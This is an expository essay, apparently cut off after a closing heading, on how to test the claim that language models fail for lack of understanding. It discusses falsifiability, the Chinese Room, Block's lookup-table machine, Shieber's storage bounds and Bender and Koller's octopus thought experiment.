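# How to Test the Claim That Language Models Fail Because They Lack Understanding

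## The parts of the claim and what it takes to refute it

A language model, the part of a chatbot such as ChatGPT that produces the words, is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. Language models write essays and computer programs, but they also make mistakes that hardly any person would make. A common explanation is that the model does not understand what it is writing about. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such a system could understand anything at all. In a 2022 survey of people working on natural-language processing, 51% of the 480 respondents agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) took this result as a sign of how stark the division was. People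 less often ask what evidence would show that a lack of understanding does not explain the mistakes.

Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues gave multiplication problems to three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and checked the answer at each step. The models were perfect on one- and two-digit numbers but got hardly any of the four- and five-digit problems right. The team then trained GPT-3 further, on almost every problem up to four digits by two. It came close to perfect on the examples it had trained on but did worse on new ones. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya (2024) reported this as evidence that the model had failed to learn the reasoning behind the method. In conversation, people put this as "it can't do long multiplication because it doesn't understand multiplication." Those models are old now, but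 people have made the same kind of claim about one task after another.

### What the sentence asserts

The first part of the claim to specify is the system that supposedly lacks understanding. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, recommend putting every such question in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the thing it is supposed to understand. They point out that S is often vague. It can be a class of techniques ("language models"), one trained model with its settings frozen, that model with access to a search engine or a calculator, or the model and the person prompting it, taken as a unit. A claim that a model cannot multiply on its own does not cover the same model with a calculator. The choice of system can also make a large difference to test results. GeneGPT, which connects an OpenAI model to online genetics databases, scored 0.83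 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses this comparison to argue that claims about ability should specify the whole system.

Many versions of the claim also rest on how models are trained. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text split into tokens (words or parts of words), and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of about 4.6. An automatic procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average error. Developers then train the model further on examples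 of instructions with good responses, and on people's preferences between answers. Most current models also train on problems with checkable solutions, on images or on the use of tools, and some, called reasoning models, learn to write intermediate text before they answer. Lin stresses that tuning on instructions and human feedback changes the same weights that pretraining set, so the tuned model is not a pure text predictor with a filter on top. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while people use the model.

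The claim also has to specify the task, including how many digits the numbers have, how many answers must be right out of how many, and whether the model can write out its working. Some claims name no task that a model could pass or fail. Lin found, for example, that the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, in policies current in April 2026, state that language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin wants the publishers to say which concrete performance they mean and how reliably a given system delivers it.

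Of the words in the claim, "cannot" has the widest range of meanings. It may mean that GPT-4, as released, fails today, that no larger model of the same kind will do better, or that nothing trained on language ever could. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote in a 2022 essay, quoted by Mitchell and Krakauer, that such a system could never come close to matching human thought, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) contains an equally broad argument that these models cannot understand language, because all they do in training is read text and nobody learns what a language means just by reading it. The multiplication results bear on the first meaning and give the third a little support at most. Anyone who applies the third to today's systems also has to explain why the later stages of training make no difference.

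The remaining word to explain is "because". In an invented example, a teacher called Ruth says that a certain model cannot solve lift puzzles because it does not understand what a lift is. In a typical puzzle, Ann, Ben and Cal get into an empty lift. Ben gets out at the second floor and holds the door for Dee, who gets in. The model has to say who is inside when the lift reaches the fifth floor. Ruth has made a performance claim, that this model will fail these puzzles. She has also assumed, probably without saying so, the necessity premise, that nothing can solve them without understanding lifts. And she has made a causal claim, that the model fails because it lacks that understanding.

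A model can lack understanding and fail for some other reason. Suppose that the model doesn't understand what a lift is, and that the program Ruth uses to reach it also cuts every answer off after one word. A model that understood lifts perfectly would fail in the same way, so it is false that this model fails because it lacks understanding. To support "because", Ruth needs some reason to think that the model would succeed if it had the understanding and nothing else changed.

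The necessity premise mostly goes unstated. Mitchell and Krakauer say that researchers assume a good score requires humanlike understanding when they give tests names such as "reading comprehension" and "commonsense reasoning". Their own answer to whether it does is "Not necessarily." Dziri told Ananya that for humans "understanding is a prerequisite for the ability to generate the correct text", which is the necessity premise applied to people. Whether it also holds for a machine that learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime is a separate question.

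### Prediction and refutation

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Such a theory is falsifiable, which doesn't mean it is false. Popper often contrasted Einstein's theory with Freud's. General relativity predicted a definite bending of starlight near the Sun, at odds with Newton's physics, and Arthur Eddington's measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have contradicted it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* retells Popper's example about Freud's theory, in which one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another jumps in to save it. A Freudian can explain the murder by repression and the rescue by sublimation, so neither man's behaviour could count against the theory. Popper also wrote that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand" (quoted in the Stanford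 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*).

Ruth's performance claim can easily meet this standard if she writes twenty puzzles and predicts that the model will get fewer than five right. The sweeping version, that no system trained on text will ever solve such puzzles, is also falsifiable. It is in one respect easier to refute, because a single genuine counterexample would be enough, though no number of failures could prove it. The optimist's reply, that some bigger model will solve them one day, could be proved by one success but not refuted by any number of failures. The statement that 51% agreed with in the 2022 survey was of this kind, so no model's failure could show it to be false.

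Suppose Ruth runs her test and the model gets seventeen right. This may not refute her claim. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist writing at the start of the twentieth century, argued that nobody can test a hypothesis by itself. Any prediction also depends on other beliefs, called auxiliary assumptions, about the instruments and the surroundings. If the prediction fails, the fault may lie in any of them. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge, and added that a person can hold on to any belief "come what may" by making large enough changes to their other beliefs. This is known as the Duhem–Quine thesis. Ruth's auxiliary assumptions include that the puzzles were clear, that her answer key was right, and that the puzzles and their solutions were not in the training data.

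Ruth might well blame the training data, and she might be right. On Popper's view, such a rescue is legitimate if it yields a new prediction that could fail. Astronomy has two famous examples. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory implied, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They worked out where the planet had to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Astronomers also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts that Vulcan did not exist, and that Mercury's orbit was explained only by Einstein's theory. Both proposals met Popper's condition, because each predicted a planet that observers could look for. Ruth can test her own explanation by writing twenty new puzzles that nobody has published. If leaked answers explain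 the seventeen, the score should drop. If she says only that the model must have seen something similar somewhere, her explanation is compatible with any score.

### The two forks

If she writes the fresh puzzles and the model gets eighteen right, her performance claim is false by any reasonable standard. She derived it from two premises, that the model does not understand lifts and that the puzzles cannot be solved without understanding lifts. If U is "the model understands" and T is "the model does the task", the premises are ¬U and T → U, which together entail ¬T. Since T turned out to be true, at least one premise is false, but neither logic nor the score determines which. Either the model understands lifts, or the puzzles can be solved without understanding them.

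People drew different conclusions from the same chess result. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no pure chess program would ever beat everyone. He suggested that a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes the passage, which combined a performance claim with a necessity premise years before Deep Blue played. In February 1996, IBM's Deep Blue won the opening game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who recovered to win the match. A New York Times story, which ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, quotes Hofstadter's response: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion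 within ten years, said Deep Blue could recognise which lines of play were not worth searching, and he was willing to call that thinking. The philosopher John Searle compared the machine to a pocket calculator and said that human intelligence requires consciousness.

Hofstadter's change of mind was respectable because he had committed to a belief about chess beforehand and then gave it up. He also had evidence for the change, since Deep Blue, as Davis observes, could not have answered the question "What is checkmate?" A critic who never committed to the necessity premise has no such belief to give up. When a model solves lift puzzles, this critic can say that they only ever required bookkeeping and that the next task is the real test, then do the same when a model completes that task. Trott (2022), in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, calls the extreme case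 axiomatic rejection: if models by definition cannot understand, then any test that a model passes must be a bad test.

Saying that a test did not require understanding need not be an evasion. BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test of reading a short argument and picking the statement that fits it. Researchers noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the test to remove this clue, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing. The experiment showed that a model could score well on the original test without following the arguments. Mitchell and Krakauer use the case to illustrate shortcuts, which are ways of getting answers right without the ability that the test is meant to measure.

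A failure also has more than one possible explanation. The claim that a model understands lifts (U) predicts that it will solve the puzzles (T) only if we add auxiliary assumptions (A), so the prediction has the form (U and A) → T. If the model fails, either it lacks understanding or at least one of the assumptions is false. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies this argument from Duhem and Quine to tests of language models and thinks we should often suspect the test first, because methods for checking such tests are still immature.

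Psychologists have long distinguished competence, which is what a system is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. A student who knows the material may do badly on a test because of nerves. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the same example and argues that language models have their own counterparts to nerves, such as a test format that demands more than the ability being tested. Performance can also exceed competence, as it did with BERT.

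An enthusiast can misuse the forks as freely as a critic can, by crediting every success to understanding and blaming every failure on a bad prompt. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the critic's version, in which someone who treats understanding as all or nothing takes any shortfall against humans as proof that it is absent and can dismiss any success as memorisation. Trott asks both camps to say in advance what would count as evidence for and against.

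### What "understanding" might mean

"Understanding" has at least three senses in this debate. One is knowing what words mean. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle, which people know from having felt one, whereas a model has only been trained on text that contains the word. Another is the ability to use an idea in unfamiliar cases, say what would happen if things were different, and explain the idea to someone else. A third is the conscious experience of comprehending something. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness, and Chen and colleagues note that no measure of subjective experience is widely accepted.

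Chen and colleagues give an example of how the definition of understanding can affect which of two programs someone prefers. Both programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who thinks understanding consists in test performance will prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who thinks it consists in what a system has inside will prefer EQUATION, which represents how distance depends on time. They can disagree in this way while accepting the same scores. Only EQUATION could answer for a time missing from the table, which might win over someone who cares about performance in new cases.

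Ruth's claim means something different under each sense of "understanding." If understanding lifts is just the ability to solve many kinds of lift problems, broad enough success would show that the model understands them, but "it fails because it doesn't understand" then comes close to saying that it fails because it can't solve such problems. If understanding means conscious comprehension, no score is evidence about it without an argument that the puzzles require experience, which would be hard to make for lift puzzles. The necessity premise has the most substance when understanding means having a certain kind of internal model, because it then means that there is no other way to get the answers. Mitchell and Krakauer leave open that there may be another way. They ask whether, if statistical correlations on a vast scale can do everything that human concepts do, it would still make sense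 to call them shortcuts, or whether that would be a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

There are five competing views of what a proper test would be. The first is that behaviour cannot settle whether a system understands, because a system could give all the right answers without understanding any of them, as in Searle's Chinese Room. The second is that learning from text alone leaves a gap between words and the world, and that this gap will show in what models get wrong. Many experimenters hold a third view, that well-designed problems that can't be solved by shortcuts can reveal a lack of understanding. The fourth is that critics who keep predicting failures that do not last should lose confidence in the claim. The fifth is that a test has to examine the mechanisms inside the model that produce its answers, rather than the answers themselves.

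## The view that behaviour cannot settle whether a system understands

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A computer then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version now called the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell the machine from a person. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting this right after five minutes of questions. He did not treat failure as proof that a machine could not think, because a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it played the game badly.

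The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, people instead follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks" and rely on what others say and do. Oral examiners do the same when they ask questions to find out whether a student understands the material or has learned it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet has "a summer's day" and not "a winter's day", which would scan just as well. The machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep answering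 like this.

Chatbots have made the disagreement more pressing. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, presents it as three statements that cannot all be true: anything that passes the Turing test can think, current language models pass it, and current language models do not think. Some people resolve the conflict by denying that the models have really passed. Rapaport thinks what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a model to be intelligent, since they will act on its output. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block would reject the first statement however well the models performed.

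### The Chinese Room

Searle was responding to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story leaves this out. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that it literally understood the story.

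In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined doing a program's work himself. He knows no Chinese, and he is alone in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him two more batches, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and choosing which ones to hand back. Without his knowing it, they call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. In time he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". He answers questions about stories in English just as well. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell that he understands the English but none of the Chinese.

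Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks in the room, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. In his view, rules about the shapes of symbols (syntax) don't supply their meaning (semantics). He denied only that running a program is enough for understanding. He considered brains to be machines that think, and he left open whether something with a different chemistry could understand too.

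Some researchers at Berkeley answered that the man is only one part of a system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded to this "systems reply" by supposing that the man memorises everything and works in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. A defender can say that a subsystem in his head understands it without his knowing. Searle objected that the only reason to believe in this subsystem is that the answers are right, and the dispute was about whether right answers are enough to show understanding.

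That objection is fair, but Searle also relies on the man's own sense that he understands nothing, which is weaker evidence than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment in which Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and knows what it is doing. Since none of the neurons understands English, they would wrongly find it implausible that together they produce someone who does.

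The "robot reply", which came from Yale, puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have some connection to things. Searle pointed out that this already concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and follows the rules as before.

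Others at Yale put Turing's point to Searle, that we know other people understand only by how they behave. Searle replied that the question was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do. He gives a better answer elsewhere in the same paper. If a robot behaved just like a person, he wrote, it would be rational to suppose that it had a mind, until we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. We judge that apes and dogs have minds from their behaviour and from the fact that their bodies are made of the same kind of stuff as ours. Turing's charge of solipsism therefore does not apply to Searle, who has a second source of evidence about other people. But that evidence is about what is inside them, and an interrogator at a keyboard cannot collect it.

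### Why Searle's argument predicts no failure

Searle assumes from the start that the room performs perfectly. The man inside does the task without understanding, so the room is a counterexample to the necessity premise, that doing the task requires understanding (T → U). Suppose Ruth says that language models only shuffle symbols, as Searle showed, and that this one will therefore never solve her lift puzzles. To get from the model's lack of understanding to its failure, she needs the necessity premise. But her reason for thinking the model doesn't understand is Searle's story, in which that premise is false. If she gives up the story, she loses that reason.

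The Chinese room doesn't support her causal claim either. The man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't affect the answers that come out of the room. If an answer were wrong, the cause would be a gap in the rules or a mistake in following them. Searle said in the same paper that he had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

Ruth may reasonably doubt that anyone could write rules good enough for Searle's room. But this is a claim about what programs can do, and she can't support it with a thought experiment that assumes such rules exist. Unlike Searle, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller expect the behaviour of a system trained only on text to reveal that it doesn't understand.

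### Block's lookup table

Searle's argument covers every possible program, while Ned Block's, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), needs only one unintelligent program. The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A team picks out those in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say, and records them on tape. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

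The machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, and the same method would work for a test of any length, provided the programmers knew the length beforehand. Yet Block judged that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

People judge each other in a similar way. In another of Block's examples, Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. He plays black in one game and white in the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Anyone who learns this stops thinking him a genius, although the moves are the same. Block denied intelligence only to systems whose processing is as crude as his machine's. He thought it would be chauvinism to deny it to Martians because their psychology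 was different from ours.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that we can tell Block's machine lacks understanding from the nature of its linguistic behaviour, rather than from its inner process. If so, Block's example does not show that behaviour cannot settle whether a system understands.

Philosophers now call the machine "Blockhead", and Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies the example to language models. The worry is that the models have simply stored the answers to many questions during training.

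### The answer from size

Block considered the objection that his machine is impossible because it would have to store too much. He roughly estimated that an hour's test would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ recorded conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because it is a counterexample to his opponents' claim about what intelligence is. He added that the laws of nature might even allow the machine, since a space the size of a human head could hold all the recordings if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible.

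In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts the logical point and asks what a test could establish about a machine that really exists. His answer has two steps. The first addresses the possibility that the machine has stored just the conversations that the interrogator happens to try. Suppose a machine counts as having a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible lines of questioning. If the interrogator picks k lines at random, the probability that a machine below that threshold would respond sensibly to three-quarters of them is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 lines and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A good result on random questions is therefore strong evidence about how the machine would respond to the questions the interrogator didn't ask.

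The second step is to compare the storage a table would need for so many questions with the storage the universe could provide. Shieber assumes that one bit needs a region at least about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which allows 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect us has a volume of at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres. Multiplying the two gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he increases to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of texts the table has to cover. The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is about 670 on Shieber's rounding. Even a table that filled that whole volume could therefore cover texts only up to about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

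The result hardly depends on the exact physical limit. Work on quantum gravity gives a tighter limit of 10¹²⁰ bits, which makes the critical test shorter. Shieber points out that this limit holds however finely matter can be divided, so Block's tapes would not fit. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table could cover only about 4,000 characters, well under five minutes of conversation. In *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines*, Shieber (2014) shortens the estimate further by accounting for the time communication takes.

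At one bit per character, there are 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible questions of 400 characters, the length of a short paragraph. Even with one-bit replies, a table covering them all would use every bit that the tighter limit allows. Covering only half would save as much space as shortening the questions by one character. A language model whose weights filled a terabyte, about 2⁴³ bits, could not serve as a table for questions much longer than 43 characters.

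So a model that reliably gives sensible answers to long, unpredictable questions is not reading them off a list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the limit of such lists with a smaller example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and has no entry for 13 × 12. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a model that moves beyond stored answers during training. It first memorises answers, then learns a general method for computing them, and then loses the memorised part.

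Shieber's calculation applies to an interrogator who may ask anything, so the argument from size is much weaker when the questions are few or well known. Twenty published lift puzzles and their solutions would fit on a sheet of paper, and a model could have stored them all.

It also doesn't apply to compact programs. Searle's rule book need not be a table, and a short set of rules can generate an unlimited number of answers. Block described a computer that holds a theory of someone's neurons and works out, step by step, what that person would say. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so a longer conversation doesn't need more storage. He called this device "arguably" unintelligent, though Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that this went too far. Shieber claims to have defeated only the lookup-table argument, and he leaves open that another argument against the Turing test might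 work. He does not try to refute Searle, whose premise he considers "an article of faith that is too woolly to argue against".

### Bodies and experience

Many people who think that language models understand nothing would attribute this to the models' lack of contact with the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in 1990 Stevan Harnad compared a system that defines its symbols only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The philosopher Cheryl Chen says in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* that we assume someone who remarks "It's raining" has felt rain on their skin. She thinks genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not".

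A critic can make this kind of claim without predicting how models will score, and can maintain it even if a model scores perfectly. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, accepts that models capture systematic relations between words but denies that these relations amount to meaning, because human concepts also rest on perception, action and shared norms.

Observation can still bear on the claim, because anyone can check what a system is connected to. Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, points out that some models now link words to images. One of them can name an apple in front of a phone's camera and suggest a dessert to make with it. If understanding requires a connection between words and things, this model has at least part of what it needs. Searle's answer to the robot reply implies that the camera adds no understanding, so he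 disagrees with those who think a body would make the difference. They need to say how much contact with the world is enough, and of what kind, because otherwise they can respond to each new sensor by asking for another.

Another version of this view makes understanding a matter of conscious experience. Searle's 1980 paper is about understanding, but by 2010 he was describing its conclusion as one about "consciousness or intentionality", where intentionality is the property of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this change. Wright objects that anyone who defines understanding by experience has made their case "impervious to counterargument", since nobody has a way to find out whether a computer has experiences. He would rather define understanding as processing information in broadly the way human brains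 do when people understand something, which researchers can look for.

### Whether the claim has to be testable

Wright's complaint applies more widely. If no possible answer from a model would count against the claim that it doesn't understand, one may wonder what the claim means. Turing called his original question, "Can machines think?", "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

Popper, however, offered falsifiability as a way to tell science from other subjects, not sense from nonsense. Mathematicians don't test whether there is a largest prime number by experiment. The claim that Jones is no chess genius isn't a prediction about his results either. People defend or attack such claims with arguments and examples, and either side can lose. Searle tried to refute the systems reply this way, arguing that it would force us to say that stomachs understand things, since a stomach also processes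 information at some level of description. Cole tried to refute Searle in the same way with his example of conscious neurons.

The view that behaviour can settle the question also depends on a conceptual claim. Block asked what empirical evidence could show that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies. A thousand successful conversations would show that a machine has this capacity, but they couldn't show that the capacity is intelligence. Those who hold that passing the test is enough must argue for that claim, just as Searle must argue that it isn't enough.

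This is a good defence of Searle and Block, who were making claims about what understanding and intelligence are, but it doesn't help explain a model's mistakes. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports O'Connor's conclusion that behavioural evidence alone cannot resolve whether language models take part in language as people do. Anyone who agrees must apply that conclusion to failures as well as successes. A critic who says that good answers prove nothing cannot consistently offer a bad answer as proof that the model doesn't understand.

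## The view that learning from text alone leaves a gap that will show

Searle assumed that the answers from his room would be perfect. Bender and Koller (2020), by contrast, argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding) that a system that has learned only from text has no way to learn what the text means, and that it therefore "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Evidence could count against this claim, and the paper gives several examples that people have tried to turn into tests.

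### Meaning as a relation

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, written M ⊆ E × I. This is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a real window, but an intent can also concern an abstract world, such as a bank account or a computer's file system.

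A listener does this in two steps. They first find the expression's standing meaning in English, s, which stays the same whenever people use it. The relation C ⊆ E × S pairs expressions with these meanings. The listener then combines s with what they know about the situation and the speaker. For example, someone asked by a photographer to "do a Napoleon" has to work out that they should tuck a hand inside their coat.

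A text-only learner sees many expressions but never the intents or standing meanings that go with them. Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text is enough for it to learn how expressions relate to either. For the argument's strongest case, suppose that a robot obeys the commands LEFT, RIGHT and MOVE, and that a model reads a million programs made up of randomly chosen commands. The model could not learn from the text which command turns the robot left.

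But people choose words for their meanings, and those choices leave patterns in the text. Bender and Koller accept that language models learn "some reflection of meaning" from these patterns. Much of the disagreement is about how much of the meaning a learner could recover from them.

They also appeal to how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. In one experiment, infants learning English picked up distinctions between Mandarin sounds from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. This is a good answer to the argument that machines must be able to learn meaning from text because children learn it just by listening. It is weaker evidence that machines can't, since a model is trained on far more language than any child hears and may learn in a different way.

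### The octopus

In the paper's best-known thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and he learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

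Bender and Koller think O could manage small talk, because its purpose is mainly social. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one, and asks for suggestions. O has never seen a rope or a coconut. He replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that when A talked about ropes and nails. This may satisfy A, but only because she reads meaning into it. Bender and Koller say O finally fails when an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon.

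To refute the catapult prediction, a text-only system would have to give useful comments on a device that its training text never described. Chatbots now comment in detail on designs their users have just made up, but most of these chatbots have had other training as well. A fair test would also have to settle what O has read. Bender and Koller say the amount doesn't matter, because O can listen for as long as he likes. But the content surely matters, since a person who had read only small talk couldn't help with a catapult either.

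Bender and Koller tried the bear example on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. When asked for help directly, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a longer prompt, in which a survivalist is about to give advice, and printed the first five continuations. In one, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and in another it was to strap the sticks to one's chest. They judged that none of the five would help A, and they thought this was because GPT-2 didn't know what the prompt meant.

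In 2020, the blogger Gwern Branwen gave some of the same prompts to GPT-3, which OpenAI had also trained only to predict text, and got sensible-sounding advice after some work on the wording. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, objects that Branwen had to engineer the prompt and that the model may have recalled park-service advice on bears. Using a new emergency and a fixed wording would address both objections. Branwen also complained that the question has no right answer. A person should use the sticks to look bigger with one common kind of North American bear, but play dead with another. GPT-3 met Bender and Koller's training conditions, but they never said what a good answer would contain, so there was no standard for deciding whether it passed.

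### Three plus five

The paper's clearest prediction is in its last appendix and concerns a problem whose answer everyone agrees on. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and again printed five continuations. Four gave the answer as seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. The problem, they wrote, was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any language model trained only to predict text.

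Branwen found that GPT-3 got arithmetic questions of this kind right, so the prediction failed within the year. One could reply that GPT-3 had memorised the sum, which Bender and Koller may never have meant to rule out. But they didn't make an exception for memorised sums, and to add one now they would have to name sums outside the training data that a pure language model will get wrong.

The result also counts against their explanation of GPT-2's failure. Both models learned from text alone, so if one can do the sum, learning from text alone can't be what stopped the other. *To Dissect an Octopus* suggests a different explanation. GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages, and what comes next on a web page is often a joke, a story or a mistake. People write "pigs fly" more readily than "pigs walk", because nobody needs to be told that pigs walk. A model that has learned such habits may write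 something false even if it has the information to do better.

### Programs and photographs

Two more of the paper's examples specify exactly what the model is trained on. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. The experimenter then asks it to run a program and report the result. In the other, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing linking the text to the photographs. The experimenter then shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping.

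Bender and Koller call these tests "ridiculous" and want readers to notice what the training data lacks that makes it unfair to expect a model to pass. A model that passed under the stated conditions would still prove them wrong. Current models can say what many short programs will print and answer questions about photographs, but they were also trained on programming manuals, worked examples, and images paired with words. Their success therefore does not refute either prediction.

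The Java experiment would be hard to set up. GitHub code includes unit tests, which are short checks that a program returns the right result for a given input, and comments often give examples. An experimenter could delete all of these, but *To Dissect an Octopus* points out that clues would remain. When programmers look something up in an array, they nearly always use a number within its bounds, and a model might work out some arithmetic from this. If a model passed, a critic could say that the leftover clues were a kind of input and output, so both sides would need to agree beforehand on what to delete.

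### How many of the predictions have failed

Branwen later argued online with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, about how many of these claims had turned out to be false. Branwen thought most of them had. Against the claim about ropes and coconuts, he cited systems that connect a language model to a camera or a robot without changing the model's weights. He took their success to show that models trained on text already contain a lot of visual information.

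Greenblatt also thought the paper was wrong, but he thought only one of its predictions had failed, the one about the sum. He said that whether anyone had refuted the octopus examples depended on what O had overheard, and that O might well fail if it had overheard only trivial notes. Branwen answered that A and B talk about much more than that. Greenblatt thought the Java and photograph predictions were probably true but uninteresting, because a developer can train a model on more varied data. Branwen called the photograph prediction false. He would not have been surprised if a model trained on code alone learned to predict outputs, although he knew of no experiment on exactly that case.

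Greenblatt's count is right if each prediction includes its training conditions. To connect a language model to a camera, someone has to train the connection on images paired with words, and Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn meaning from such pairs. Branwen's examples are better evidence against the idea that text teaches a model nothing useful about the world, which Bender and Koller didn't claim. They wrote that what a model learns from text might help another system learn meaning, "without being meaning itself".

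Bender also co-authored the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", and people disagree about that claim in much the same way. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* describes the claim as refuted on some interpretations and still valid on others, and attributes the confusion to a lack of clear definitions.

### What they say about translation

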